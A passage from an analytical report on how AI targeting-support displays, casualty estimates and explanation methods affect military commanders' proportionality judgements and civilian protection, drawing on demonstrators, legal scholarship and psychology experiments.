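The project began with scenarios from a former military legal officer. Workshops with philosophers, lawyers and human factors experts then produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months. Even when the framework's rule is right, the neural network can misclassify the person it applies to. For example, the framework may protect anyone who surrenders, but the network may not recognise that a man with only one hand raised is surrendering.

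An alert marks a person the operator should not aim at. If alerts marked three pedestrians beside an enemy vehicle, the operator would still have to judge whether attacking the vehicle was proportionate, because the law permits some incidental harm to civilians. The blast damage probability is more relevant to that judgment, but Roberson and colleagues only list it among the things the user can see and do not explain how the software calculates it.

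Operators might also treat the absence of an alert as permission to attack. If there are 40 civilians in a street and the software recognises 95% of them, the operator gets no alert for the other two. The operator also gets no alert for people inside the buildings unless the camera can see them. Roberson and colleagues want operators to learn when to cross-check the software and how to interpret its confidence ratings. That training would help more with the two people in the street than with those indoors.

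One of the authors works for the company and several belong to the organisation that helped design the software, so this is the developers' own account. They describe better humanitarian outcomes as the intended result. (Researchers have tested similar labels in an experiment, discussed below with the other experiments.)

In the submarine interface, an officer looks at a periscope image of three vessels. The software labels two as civilian but cannot classify the third, so it puts a red box around that vessel and displays a warning with its confidence in each label. It also warns that mistaking a warship for a civilian boat could endanger the submarine, while the opposite mistake could harm civilians.

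The officer clicks to continue, and the software logs the click. A new view shows two heatmaps, which highlight the parts of the image that contributed to the "military" and "civilian" labels. It also shows two simulations, one in which the vessel is a fishing boat and a collision rule applies because it is close and heading for the submarine, and one in which it is a warship and its movements suggest an attack. The officer zooms in on the part that looked military, recognises it as a whaling harpoon and orders the submarine to dive to avoid a collision.

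HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB used a photograph of a whaling ship to show that current technology could do this. Their classifier gave 28% to "training ship", which they treat as the more civilian label, and 20% to "patrol boat". They then hid random parts of the image and measured how the scores changed. The resulting heatmap showed that the harpoon had raised the military score and the rigging had raised the civilian one.

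An officer could easily misread 28% for a civilian ship type against 20% for a military one as "probably civilian". The classifier covered 20 ship types, so if its scores add up to 100%, the other 18 types share the remaining 52%. If other military types account for 40 of those 52 points, the military total is 60%, even though a civilian type came first. Adding up the scores would not fully solve the problem, because the classifier apparently had no whaling ships in its training data and could only divide its scores among the types it was trained on.

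Of the three screens, this one comes closest to showing the moral stakes of a mistake, but it describes them in words and doesn't estimate how many people are on the fishing boat. It also shows the consequences of choosing a label, although the officer has to choose an action. Diving might have been the safest action even if nobody had identified the boat.

In the white paper's other two examples, the software goes further towards telling the operator what to do. In one, software protecting a military camp detects a group of children playing near the perimeter and recommends asking the local police to escort them away. In the other, a chat assistant monitoring enemy vehicles in a city reports that a vehicle beside a school is not an eligible target, and predicts where a convoy could be attacked without harming civilians. When the convoy gets there, the assistant labels it a valid target,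 and the operator checks this and approves.

HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB insist that the human makes the final decision. In the submarine example, the officer gets evidence and has to interpret it. The chat assistant gives the operator a conclusion about the convoy, and an operator who doubts it would have to reconstruct the facts about nearby civilians. The screens in all three examples are schematic drawings.

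In the **combat aircraft demonstrator**, the user plays the operator of an unmanned aircraft that flies ahead of the main force to find enemy air defences. The video comes from an Airbus pilot training simulator and shows military vehicles among civilian buildings. The software marks objects it classifies as air defence systems. Three buttons below the video let the user confirm a detection, reject it or mark it for further investigation.

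The target recognition software is a proprietary Airbus product that Osswald and colleagues treated as a black box. They therefore used LIME, an explanation method that needs no access to a model's inner workings. LIME feeds the model altered versions of an image, records how the output changes and fits a simpler model to the results. The user sees a heatmap of the areas that most affected the output.

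The heatmap only helps the user judge whether the object really is an air defence system. The user can see houses in the video but gets no estimate of how many people are in them, so someone could identify every target correctly and still approve a strike that would kill dozens of civilians. Osswald and colleagues built the demonstrator to start discussions about the ethics of military AI, and it may well be good at that. The user reactions it collects could also show how often people reject a wrong detection, if the team published them.

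### Does Wood's objection apply to casualty figures?

Two of these three screens use heatmaps, and Wood doubts that such explanations help people much in combat. He cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's example of an AI system that analysed a picture of a dog. The heatmap of the evidence that the animal was a Siberian husky looked almost the same as the heatmap of the evidence that it was a transverse flute. The submarine officer had an easier case, because there was a harpoon to look at.

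Wood thinks better explanations would bring their own problems. A short one may leave out the factor that caused the mistake, while a complete one may take too long to read and require an engineer's training to understand. He also worries that armies will deploy explainable systems carelessly, for example by assuming that a soldier trained on one can operate another, or by treating explainability as a "check box" that makes a system acceptable.

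In *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, Schraagen (2024), like Wood, gives priority to explainability for engineers. He says developers and certification authorities need it to examine a system, and that users and regulators could also benefit in some cases.

Wood's alternative is for soldiers to gain long experience with one system. He gives the example of his dog, Buddy. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing, including sniffing for food that Buddy knows is there and sniffing for something disgusting to roll in. A stranger with a written description of all six would still struggle to tell them apart, because "faster and more frantic" means little to someone who has never seen Buddy sniff normally.

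His most serious example is Iran Air Flight 655. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship with an advanced combat system, mistook the airliner for an Iranian fighter jet and shot it down, killing 290 people. Wood argues that the crew understood well enough how the system worked. He blames failures in how people worked with the machine and with each other, and thinks better communication between units would have prevented the attack.

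A standard casualty estimate would probably not have saved the airliner either. If the crew had assumed that the aircraft was a fighter, the estimate would have been zero civilian deaths. A display that allowed for misidentification, with a 5% chance that the aircraft was an airliner carrying 290 people, would have shown an expected toll of 14.5 civilian deaths. Even a crew that was 95% sure might have hesitated at that number. But somebody would have had to estimate that probability within minutes, while the crew believed they were under threat.

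One part of Wood's objection, that explanations mainly serve engineers, does not apply to casualty figures, because users cannot learn from experience with the software who is next to the target.

Overload is still partly a problem. A commander can read an estimate of 12 civilian casualties in a second, but to use it properly, they should know whether it includes injuries, how old the images are and how likely the building is to be the wrong one. The figure is misleading without these details, but showing all of them makes the screen slow to read.

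Casualty figures may also be harder to check than heatmaps. The submarine officer could zoom in and see that the software had reacted to a harpoon. A commander who sees "12" for an apartment block can't see the people inside, and can check the figure only against another source of information, which may not exist or may take hours to obtain.

Wood's worry that explanations make soldiers careless seems to apply fully to casualty figures. Commanders could treat checking that a figure is below the limit as a formality. A commander who moved to a new unit might also assume that its figures count deaths and injuries, as the old unit's did, when they count only deaths. Wood supports his worry with arguments and examples but no experiment, so it is plausible but unproven for casualty figures too.

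Wood's remedy would be harder to apply to casualty estimates. A dog handler learns from experience by seeing what the dog does next, and an operator of target recognition software will sometimes see it mistake a tractor for a tank. But a commander who approves strikes for a year may never find out how many people died in the buildings. Unless someone counted the dead after the strikes and reported the results back, the commander would have little chance to learn when the estimates were wrong.

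## Can a number settle whether civilian harm is excessive?

Even if an accurate estimate showed that a night strike on the headquarters would kill or injure 12 civilians, the commander would still have to decide whether 12 is excessive. Some legal scholars argue that showing the number could make the decision worse.

### The case against the number

The objection has four premises.

1. **Proportionality compares unlike things.** Dead and injured civilians and ruined homes are on one side, and a weakened enemy is on the other. No common measure covers both.
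2. **Military advantage has no agreed unit.** It can mean a captured bridge, a dead general or an extra day to prepare a defence. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, a political scientist, described the problem in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* as a missing coefficient. If harm is excessive when it is greater than k times the military advantage, nobody can say what k should be.
3. **"Excessive" calls for judgement in context.** A speed limit is a rule that anyone can check with a radar gun. Proportionality is a looser standard, and lawyers apply it by asking what a reasonable military commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. The same headquarters may matter a great deal on the eve of an offensive and very little once most of its staff have moved out.
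4. **A precise figure for one side makes that side look complete.** The commander sees "12" and may assume that it covers all the harm, although it leaves out the families who lose their homes and the clinic that has to close.

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that decision-support systems may turn proportionality into a numerical computation and push legal and ethical reasoning aside. She uses the term "quantification fallacy" for the belief that measurable inputs and outputs can capture a moral and legal judgement. She regards AI as the latest step in a longer trend. During the Vietnam War, the US military used the Hamlet Evaluation System to measure the South Vietnamese government's control of the countryside. The scores depended on subjective reports and manipulated data, so they were a poor guide to conditions on the ground.

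The legal scholar Taylor Woodcock, whose work Dorsey cites, concludes that software recommendations about whether an attack is proportionate are not fit for purpose. A machine-learning system compares the attack with patterns in its training data, but a commander has to judge it on its own facts, including facts that never appeared in the data, and has to understand what it means to take a life. Woodcock has a more limited objection to systems that only supply information, which is that they select what the commander sees, so their errors and gaps can shape the decision unnoticed.

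Woodcock's stronger argument applies to software that gives a verdict, but not to a casualty estimate, which is information. Maathuis (2026) has modelled proportionality with expert-based rules for collateral damage and military advantage. The model covers 54 combinations of circumstances, and Maathuis compares a case that counts only physical harm with one that also counts psychological injury. The comparison could show how much the verdict depends on what counts as harm. But the rules already contain the experts' view of how much harm is too much, and other experts might have supplied different rules.

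The first three premises seem right to me, but they show only that no casualty figure can settle whether an attack is excessive.

The fourth is a prediction about psychology. A commander might overlook harm that the number omits, or might give the number too much weight because the military advantage is described only in a sentence. Legal argument cannot show which happens more often.

### What a figure can do without settling the question

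People often compare unlike things. A city council choosing between a playground and a safer road junction has no common unit for play and injuries, but it would still want to know how many people get injured at the junction each year. Similarly, a casualty estimate can inform a commander's judgement without replacing it. Commanders already rely on such estimates, so a ban on AI displays would leave them with the older estimates.

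Describing harm only in words can also hide how large it is. "Some civilians may be nearby" could describe both the night strike with 12 expected casualties and the day strike with 250. Without numbers, nobody can add up the expected harm from 100 strikes or compare the predictions with actual casualties.

Dorsey accepts that AI tools can sometimes help protect civilians by preventing violations of the law. She cites *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, a 2022 report by Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski for the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation. She is concerned about tools that guide or take over the judgement. A tool that alerts the commander to a family the planners had missed gives the commander more to reason about.

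If two attacks on the headquarters would bring the same military advantage, the one that would harm fewer civilians is better whatever the value of the missing coefficient, k. The commander needs k only to decide whether even that attack would do too much harm.

In a response published with the experiment described below, the Israeli jurist Mordechai Kremnitzer proposed expressing military advantage, where possible, as lives saved, so that it is easier to compare with civilian harm. If planners expected the strike on the headquarters to prevent 40 deaths, the commander could compare 12 casualties with 40 lives saved. But the estimate of lives saved would probably be much more speculative than the casualty estimate, and planners who wanted the strike would have a reason to inflate it. A common unit would not define "excessive" either, because the law does not say how many lives an attack must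 save to justify one civilian death.

Kremnitzer also recommended a test that needs no unit of measurement, in which attackers ask how many of their own civilians they would accept as a justified loss if the enemy stood to gain a similar advantage.

### How much do experts disagree?

The philosopher Daniel Statman and his colleagues tested whether people who know the proportionality rule apply it in similar ways. They described the experiment in a Hebrew report, *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019), and later published it in a law journal as *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020).

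The 1,483 participants were 289 academics who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the US public. Everyone read about two attacks, one on the enemy's main headquarters and one on a relatively small air base, and was told that no less harmful way existed to gain the same advantage.

Participants first said whether each target was legitimate. Those who said yes could then answer that the attack was permissible only if it killed no civilians, up to a number of civilian deaths they named, or almost regardless of how many civilians it killed. They could also say that they had no reasoned answer.

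The academics and officers chose the two extreme answers less often than the public did. As groups, they also allowed more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, which is what the proportionality rule implies if the headquarters is worth more. The researchers took this as a sign that the experts understood the rule. But the numbers they named differed widely:

| Group | Headquarters: median (middle half of answers) | Air base: median (middle half of answers) |
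|---|---:|---:|
| Academics | 125 (50–500) | 50 (15–100) |
| Officers | 50 (30–200) | 50 (20–100) |
| US public | 47.5 (10–100) | 40 (12–100) |

Even without the lowest and highest quarters, the academics' answers for the headquarters still ranged from 50 to 500. A few very large answers also pulled up the averages, so the officers' mean there was 11,448, although their median was 50.

Statman and colleagues proposed that a group shows reasonable agreement if the range covered by the middle half of its answers is no greater than the median answer, a ratio of at most 1. They divided the academics and officers by nationality, and none of the four groups met this test for either target. Non-American academics came closest, with a ratio of 1.15 for the headquarters, compared with 5.43 for American officers. American experts generally allowed more deaths than the others and disagreed more among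 themselves. Combat experience made no real difference to the officers' answers.

An accurate estimate on the headquarters card could settle the matter for most of the officers who named a number if it were as low as 12 or as high as 250. At least three-quarters of them would have accepted 12 deaths, and at least three-quarters would have rejected 250. Between 30 and 200, two officers could see the same number and reach opposite decisions. Most of the academics would also have accepted 12 deaths, but at least a quarter of those who named a number would have accepted 250. The comparison with the card is rough, since the card counts casualties and the experiment counted deaths.

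Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan drew a similar conclusion in their own commentary. They think experts can reliably recognise flagrantly excessive harm, and that the treaty's drafters may have had only such cases in mind, so they expect courts will rarely convict soldiers for disproportionate attacks.

The experiment does not show why people disagreed. Kremnitzer pointed out that participants may have held different moral views or expected the attack to achieve different amounts. If one officer answered 30 and another 200, they may have valued civilian lives equally but disagreed about the importance of the headquarters. Better information about the military advantage might narrow that gap, but it would do little to resolve a disagreement about the value of life.

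*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, an experiment with 331 lawyers and legal academics, found that morally and legally relevant facts influenced their views on the proportionality of targeted killings. *In Bello Proportionality*, a more sceptical article, argues that the wide disagreement about proportionality casts serious doubt on whether the rule can guide real decisions. It suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that starts from good character.

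Statman and colleagues also tested anchoring, which experiments discussed later in this report examine more closely. They asked some participants about an attack that would kill 30 civilians before asking for their own limit. The number affected the answers of the academics and the public, but the researchers found no such effect among the officers. This is mildly reassuring about officers, although the survey did not put them under the time pressure of a real strike.

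### When the number became a rule

Armed forces may not want each commander to choose a different limit between 30 and 200. The United States used casualty cut-off values to control who could approve a strike. According to Defense Daily, a commander who wanted to exceed the cut-off might have to appeal as high as the defense secretary. In the campaign against Islamic State, the process was supposed to take account of the target's value, the density of the area and nearby buildings such as homes and mosques.

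The American law professor Geoffrey Corn stresses that these values were meant to determine when a commander had to pass the decision to a superior, not how much civilian harm was lawful. With a cut-off of 30, a strike expected to kill 40 civilians could still be lawful if the target was important enough, and one expected to kill five could be unlawful if the target was a single sentry.

Accounts differ on when the practice began. Some say that the United States introduced cut-off values in 2011, but this is too late. WBUR (2016) reported, on the basis of US documents released by WikiLeaks, that the value in Iraq after the 2003 invasion was 30 civilians. Strikes with an estimate that high needed authorisation from Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld or President George W. Bush. McNeal's research also gives a value of 30 for the invasion. The practice therefore existed by 2003, and the 2011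 date can at most refer to a later change in the procedure. (Some accounts give 29 for Iraq, probably because that was the highest estimate that did not need approval from Washington.)

McNeal gives a figure of one for Afghanistan in 2009, compared with 30 six years earlier. The difference reflects a policy choice about how much control senior leaders wanted, because the proportionality rule had not become that much stricter.

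The values also varied within a war. In the campaign against Islamic State, some targets had a value of zero, so forces could attack them only if they expected no civilian deaths. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) gave a machine-gun position as an example of such a target, and reported that the military had become more tolerant of civilian casualties as it increased pressure on the group. Reported limits in Gaza, covered later, were sometimes much higher.

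A cut-off can become a rule in practice even if nobody intends it to. Commanders may treat an estimate below the cut-off as permission, and give a strike with 29 expected deaths less scrutiny than one with 31. Planners may adjust their assumptions to bring an estimate under the limit. A commander may also call off a lawful and important strike because seeking approval would take too long. These effects are plausible, but the public record does not show how often they happened.

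Thresholds can also restrain attacks. PBS reported that US drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen became much less frequent after the government required near-certainty that no civilians would be hurt. Other policy changes may have contributed to the fall. The standard was stated in words, so a force may be able to get some of the benefit of a threshold without choosing an acceptable number of deaths.

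The Pentagon reportedly dropped cut-off values in 2018 because it considered them ineffective. When Defense Daily covered the change, it was unclear whether the Pentagon would bring them back or adopt a non-numerical alternative. In December 2023 the Pentagon issued a broader instruction on preventing and responding to civilian harm. According to Army Times' *US revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes* (2023), the instruction followed two reviews that found the department had no codified policies for doing either.

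It is unclear to outsiders whether US commanders now use cut-off values. Removing a term from general doctrine does not stop a commander from setting a limit for one operation, and armed forces normally keep their rules of engagement secret.

### Could the attack do less harm?

A cut-off gives planners a reason to reduce expected civilian casualties only until they are within the limit. If the limit is 30, planners have to find an alternative to the day strike, with 250 expected casualties. The night strike, with 12, meets the limit, so the cut-off gives them no reason to look for an attack with three.

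Dorsey and the legal scholar Marta Bo see this as part of a wider problem, in which attention to proportionality displaces the duty to take precautions. In their view, attackers should first do everything feasible to avoid civilian harm, and only then ask whether the remaining harm is excessive. A commander who starts by asking whether 12 civilian casualties are acceptable has taken the plan for granted. If the answer is yes, the staff may work on justifying that number instead of changing the plan, even if a change could prevent nine of the casualties.

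The Israeli legal scholar Amichai Cohen drew a similar conclusion from the disagreement in Statman's experiment. He argued that the drafters deliberately left "excessive" vague, and that civilians get most of their protection from duties that commanders can actually carry out. These include familiar precautions such as warnings, as well as leaving the decision to the person who knows most about the likely effects and investigating whenever civilians are harmed. Cohen noted that international courts had convicted people of disproportionate attacks in only a few cases, all of which involved a failure to take precautions.

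A display could support this duty by comparing several attacks. The table below uses the casualty figures from the headquarters example, but the probabilities of success are invented. In the last row, the force drops a second small bomb only if the first one fails.

| Attack | Expected civilian casualties | Chance of destroying the headquarters |
|---|---:|---:|
| 500-pound bomb by day | 250 | 95% |
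| 500-pound bomb by night | 12 | 95% |
| Smaller bomb by night | 3 | 85% |
| Smaller bomb by night, with a second if needed | 3.45 | 98% |

The commander can reject the day strike without deciding what "excessive" means, because the night strike is as likely to succeed and harms far fewer people. If the enemy officers would stay in the building after a failed attack, the last option is also better than the 500-pound bomb on both measures. Assuming the two attempts are independent and put the same people at risk, the last option's expected toll is 3 + (0.15 × 3) = 3.45, and its chance of success is 1 − 0.15² = 97.75%.

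If the officers would flee, the second bomb is useless. The commander then has to decide whether a ten-percentage-point higher chance of success is worth nine more civilian casualties. Weighing such unlike things is still hard, but the question is narrower than whether 12 casualties are acceptable in an attack on a headquarters.

A comparison can also remain correct despite some errors that would make a limit unreliable. Suppose twice as many people sleep in the apartment block as the planners think. The night estimates for the two bombs would rise from 12 and 3 to 24 and 6, and the smaller bomb would still be less harmful. But a commander with a limit of 20 would have approved the larger bomb based on the estimate of 12, when the correct figure of 24 would have ruled it out. The comparison between day and night is less reliable, because it depends on two separate population figures.

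A list of alternatives helps only if it includes the right ones. Kremnitzer would include postponing the attack, which planners could easily overlook if their screen lists only bombs. People may also disagree about which precautions are "feasible", particularly if a less harmful attack puts their own soldiers in more danger. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan told participants in their experiment that no less harmful option existed, so they called for research on whether armed forces properly apply the duty to take feasible precautions.

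Even the least harmful way to attack a target can cause excessive civilian harm. If the target were a minor radio post and the least harmful option still had 50 expected civilian casualties, the commander would have to call off the attack.

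## Which variables should be shown, and in what form?

A table of alternative attacks, like the one for the headquarters, is only one possible screen. Designers have to choose which variables to show, how to express uncertainty, and when the commander sees each item. The evidence for these choices is mostly indirect, because the main experiments tested students on refugee aid and medical funding, or lawyers on criminal sentences, and none involved decisions about attacks.

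### Who chooses the variables?

Leaving a single variable off a display can mislead the people using it. The engineer Mary Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, gives the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew thought that an Iranian airliner was descending towards them when it was climbing. Their display did not show how fast its altitude was changing, so they had to compare readings from different times and work out the rate in their heads, on paper or on a calculator. Wood blames the disaster on poor teamwork, but the two explanations are compatible, because good communication matters most when nobody can read the answer off the screen.

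Engineers used to choose what an interface showed based on what they considered essential. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes human-centred design, the alternative that emerged in the 1980s. Designers watch people work, build an early version, test it with them and revise it. In one case, designers found that operators of reconnaissance drones cared about where the camera pointed, not about steering the aircraft, so they looked for interfaces that removed direct control of roll, pitch and yaw.

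This method identifies the information operators want, which may not include the information that would protect civilians. An operator who wants to point the camera at the headquarters may never ask how many people live next door. The residents have the most at stake but will never use the screen. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) lists civilians near the target as stakeholders and calls for multiple stakeholders to take part throughout the design process. Residents of a future war zone can't attend a workshop, but lawyers, commanders and people who have investigated past strikes could.

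For a strike on the headquarters, a designer could reasonably start with four items: the chance that the building is not the headquarters, the likely civilian toll, the least harmful alternative, and the age of the information. Each could give the commander a separate reason to refuse, change or delay the strike. The clinic and the water main could go on a second page, unless the expected damage to them is serious.

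### Three ways to show 2.4 deaths

Two strikes from the earlier calculation both have 2.4 expected deaths. In one, the apartment block is empty on four nights out of five, but if its 24 residents are at home, about 12 of them die. In the other, three watchmen are certain to be present, and each has an 80% chance of dying.

| Format | Apartment block | Three watchmen | What the format hides |
|---|---|---|---|
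| Single figure | 2.4 expected deaths | 2.4 expected deaths | The one-in-five chance of about 12 deaths in the block |
| 90% range | 0 to 14 deaths | 1 to 3 deaths | Which numbers inside the range are likely |
| Frequency | In 2 of 10 such strikes about 12 civilians die; in the other 8 nobody dies | In 9 of 10 such strikes two or three civilians die; in the other, usually one | The spread around 12, and what counts as "such strikes" |

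The single figure makes the two strikes look identical.

The range separates them and shows the bad case. However, a commander who sees "0 to 14" might picture about seven deaths, the middle of the range, though the chance of exactly seven is below 0.5%. The range also depends on a convention that few commanders would know. The ranges in the table leave out the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of outcomes. Cutting 10% from each end instead gives an 80% range of 0 to 12 for the block. But the narrowest range that covers 80% of the outcomes is 0 to 0, because the building is empty 80% of the time. Both are mathematically correct, but the second would show the commander no risk.

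The frequency version shows the bad case and its probability, but it still simplifies. If the residents are at home, the toll could easily be 8 or 16. If the building either collapses completely or stays up, the correct sentence is "in 1 of 10 such strikes all 24 residents die". "Such strikes" is also vague. It could mean night strikes on this building or strikes on apartment blocks in general, which may have very different records.

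All three versions apply only if the target is the headquarters. If there is a 10% chance that it isn't, the screen should also show a line such as "in 1 of 10 such strikes the building is not the headquarters and 20 civilians inside it die".

The wording of a probability also matters. Puscas discusses a proposal to show operators an 87% probability that a target is legitimate. She asks whether 87% is enough to attack, what the other 13% means, and whether the screen should call it 87% certainty or 13% uncertainty. She also cites research in which people performed better when they had information about a system's uncertainty, including when they had to take over from it. This supports showing uncertainty in some form, but doesn't establish which form to use.

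Based on the arithmetic alone, the frequency version looks best for a single strike and the average for campaign totals. This would be easy to test by giving officers the same strikes in different formats and comparing their decisions.

### Do people respond enough to larger numbers?

A correct number helps only if people react to its size. Some psychologists think that people become less sensitive to each additional death as the total grows, much as one more candle is hard to notice in a bright room, an effect they call psychophysical numbing. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) reports three experiments that tested this with students.

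In the first, 54 students imagined that they were government officials choosing what to fund. One programme would provide clean water and save 4,500 refugees from cholera in a camp of 11,000 people, and another would save the same number in a camp of 250,000. The students rated each against a transport programme and a jobs programme, rather than against each other, on a scale that the researchers converted to run from −6 to 6. The average rating was 0.45 for the small camp's programme and −0.20 for the large camp's. At the end, 44% of the students said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, and 42% had no preference.

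The second experiment asked 162 students whether to send a water-purification plane that would keep about 1,500 people alive. They chose to send it to small camps 93% of the time and to large camps 59% of the time. (The researchers left out students who wrongly thought that the plane would save more people in a small camp.)

In the third, 165 students stated how many lives a treatment must save to deserve $10 million. About 65% required more lives saved when the disease killed more people. Among these students, the median requirement was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000.

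A similar reaction could distort decisions about precautions. Suppose that moving the aimpoint would cut casualties in the day strike from 250 to 241, while using a smaller bomb would cut casualties in the night strike from 12 to 3. Each change would spare nine people, but a commander who thought like these students would find the second much more worthwhile and might not bother with the first.

The third experiment also suggests a possible remedy. The researchers showed the same students three treatments side by side and stated how many lives each would save. Most students preferred the treatment that saved the most people, and only about 16% ranked the treatments by the proportion saved. The researchers changed the information, the layout and the question at once, so it is unclear which change helped. A targeting screen could easily make all three changes by putting the options next to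 each other and labelling each with the number of people it spares.

Later attempts to repeat this research cast doubt on the effect. In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues tried to replicate the first two experiments from *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*. FORRT's index of replications lists the overall outcome as mixed. Three attempts at the first experiment found the opposite effect, which the replicators called sensitization. A designer therefore shouldn't assume that commanders will undervalue lives in large totals, and certainly shouldn't inflate the numbers to compensate.

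Another line of evidence concerns how large a death toll feels. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues describe a study in which people judged the death tolls of wars. The results fitted a power function:

perceived size = constant × (number of deaths)^0.32

With this exponent, a war with nine times as many deaths feels about twice as large. (Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues say about three times, which would need an exponent of 0.5.) If the same curve applied to single strikes, which the study did not test, 250 casualties would feel only 2.6 times as bad as 12, despite being 21 times as many. When the researchers described the same losses as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, so people's judgements were almost proportional to the numbers. The way a screen expresses a toll may therefore affect judgements as much as the size of the toll does.

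People's reactions to a casualty estimate may also depend on the numbers they are used to. An article published by the British Academy describes a model in which people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have encountered. Most deadly events kill few people, so the model predicts that people notice differences between small tolls and miss differences between large ones. It also predicts that a medium-sized disaster will seem more shocking in a country unused to mass deaths. By the same logic, 12 expected casualties might alarm a commander who usually sees zero but hardly trouble one who has spent a month approving strikes with estimates of 100.

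### Totals or descriptions of people?

Paul Slovic, one of the psychologists behind the refugee experiments, has argued for decades that numbers alone fail to move people. *Psychic Numbing and Genocide* (Slovic, 2006) draws on Mother Teresa's remark that she would act if she looked at "the one" but never if she looked at "the mass". In *Valuing life* (2024), he writes that people vigorously protect a single life when it is the only one at risk, but value it less when it is part of a larger tragedy. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* reviews related findings and reports that compassion usually levels off as the number of victims rises, and sometimes falls.

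A screen could therefore show who lives in the apartment block as well as how many people live there. It might show "24 residents: 9 children, 11 adults, 4 unknown", or even a photograph of a family on the stairs.

Showing decision-makers photographs of the civilians at risk is riskier than showing fixed categories. Analysts can describe only the people they have observed, so a family that often sits on a balcony might receive more protection than one that stays indoors. Staff who favour the strike could respond with photographs of people the enemy has killed. Much of the research on compassion also concerns giving aid to strangers, which is a different decision from limiting harm in an attack. Fixed categories would be fairer, particularly if staff used the same ones for every strike and always listed unknown residents.

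### Cummings's moral buffer

An interface can also make it easier not to think about the victims at all. Cummings calls this a moral buffer, psychological distance that lets people separate themselves from the harm they cause. She developed the idea for highly autonomous weapons in *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004).

Cummings bases part of her argument on Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, in which volunteers believed they were giving another person electric shocks on a researcher's orders. She reports that 70% refused when the victim was close by, but only 35% refused when the victim was out of sight. A missile operator may be more than 1,000 miles from the target. Cummings also thinks people treat computers as agents that share the blame, and cites interviews with 29 computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible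 for computer errors.

One of Cummings's examples is a missile strike planning tool with a cheerful cartoon dog as its help feature. She argues that the dog made the task seem more innocuous and so added to the planners' detachment. She accepts that planners are under stress, but thinks making the job more fun is the wrong way to reduce it.

Several pieces of advice follow from this:

- Designers should avoid anything that makes a weapon interface resemble a leisure game, and should take particular care when the user has to decide quickly.
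- Users should take an active part in the decision instead of monitoring a machine, even if that means more work for them.
- As few people as possible should be part of the decision, because people feel less responsible in groups, and the computer may act as one more member of the group.

The advice about the dog is easy to follow, but the evidence for the buffer is weaker than the idea's appeal suggests. Milgram varied how physically close participants were to the victim, which no change to a screen can do. Cummings offers no experiment in which a cartoon or any other design element made planners less careful. Her advice to involve few people also conflicts with the need for checks. The strike on the headquarters needs a lawyer and a damage analyst as well as a commander. A force could keep these specialists and still name one person to make the decision.

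A casualty estimate shown as "About 12 civilians die" might remind the commander that there are people in the next building, while "Below the limit" might make the same commander feel that somebody else has already made the decision. If Cummings is right, a screen should show the human consequence first and make any comparison with a limit less prominent.

Puscas mentions immersive interfaces, such as 3D virtual scenes, as a possible way to reduce moral distance. A virtual apartment block might well hold a commander's attention better than a number. But the software would have to invent whatever the sensors could not detect, and a realistic image of an empty room could be more misleading than the label "unknown".

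### One strike or the running total?

Adding a campaign's running total to the screen could make commanders less cautious rather than more. If the 100 strikes in the earlier example have already brought the total to 240 expected deaths, another strike's 2.4 raises it by 1%. One commander might dismiss that increase as negligible, while another might see the 240 and decide to stop. The results on numbing are too mixed to predict reliably which reaction would be more common.

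The total is most useful to the senior commander who sets and can change a campaign's limits. That person could review predicted and actual deaths every week, away from the pressure of any one strike. The commander deciding whether to strike the headquarters needs a narrower record of how accurate similar estimates have been. If the screen showed that the last 40 strikes beside apartment blocks had a combined estimate of 96 deaths but investigators later counted 150, the commander would have good reason to distrust tonight's estimate of 2.4.

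The commander's screen should also show earlier strikes in the same neighbourhood, because they may have changed who lives there. Residents may have fled, or families from a bombed street may have moved in with relatives.

### Information alone or a recommendation?

Cummings draws a warning from APACHE, a hospital tool that estimates how ill a patient is and can indicate when further treatment would be futile. Its designers want doctors to use it only for consultation. Cummings worries that overworked staff will come to treat its output as the default because it is usually right, and will then feel that the computer made the decision to end life support. Doctors also generally regard APACHE as good at predicting outcomes for groups of patients but not for individuals. Similarly, an estimated average of 2.4 deaths may be accurate across many strikes without predicting how many people any one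 strike will kill.

Software can help without giving a verdict. Cummings and Guerlain mapped the steps of a decision to find where automation would help controllers of the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk missile and where designers should leave it out. Puscas describes a related approach in which people keep the riskiest and most morally important tasks and software does the rest. For the headquarters, software could calculate the toll of each attack, remove any option that is worse than another on every measure, and leave the harder trade-offs to the commander.

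Even a sorted list is a mild recommendation, since people tend to start at the top. Sorting by civilian casualties would favour caution, while sorting by the chance of success would favour the larger bomb. If a force has to choose one order, the duty to take precautions is a good reason to put the least harmful option first. An alert that a less harmful option exists would serve the same purpose. (Experiments on how readily people follow machine recommendations come later in this report.)

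### Before or after the commander forms a view?

Anchoring, the pull of a number already seen, affects professionals too. *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) describes an experiment in which German legal professionals read about a shoplifter and then rolled a pair of dice to produce the prosecutor's sentencing demand in months, so they knew the number had nothing to do with the crime. The researchers had loaded the dice so that the total was always 3 or 9. Participants who rolled a 9 chose an average sentence of about eight months, compared with about five months for those who rolled a 3.

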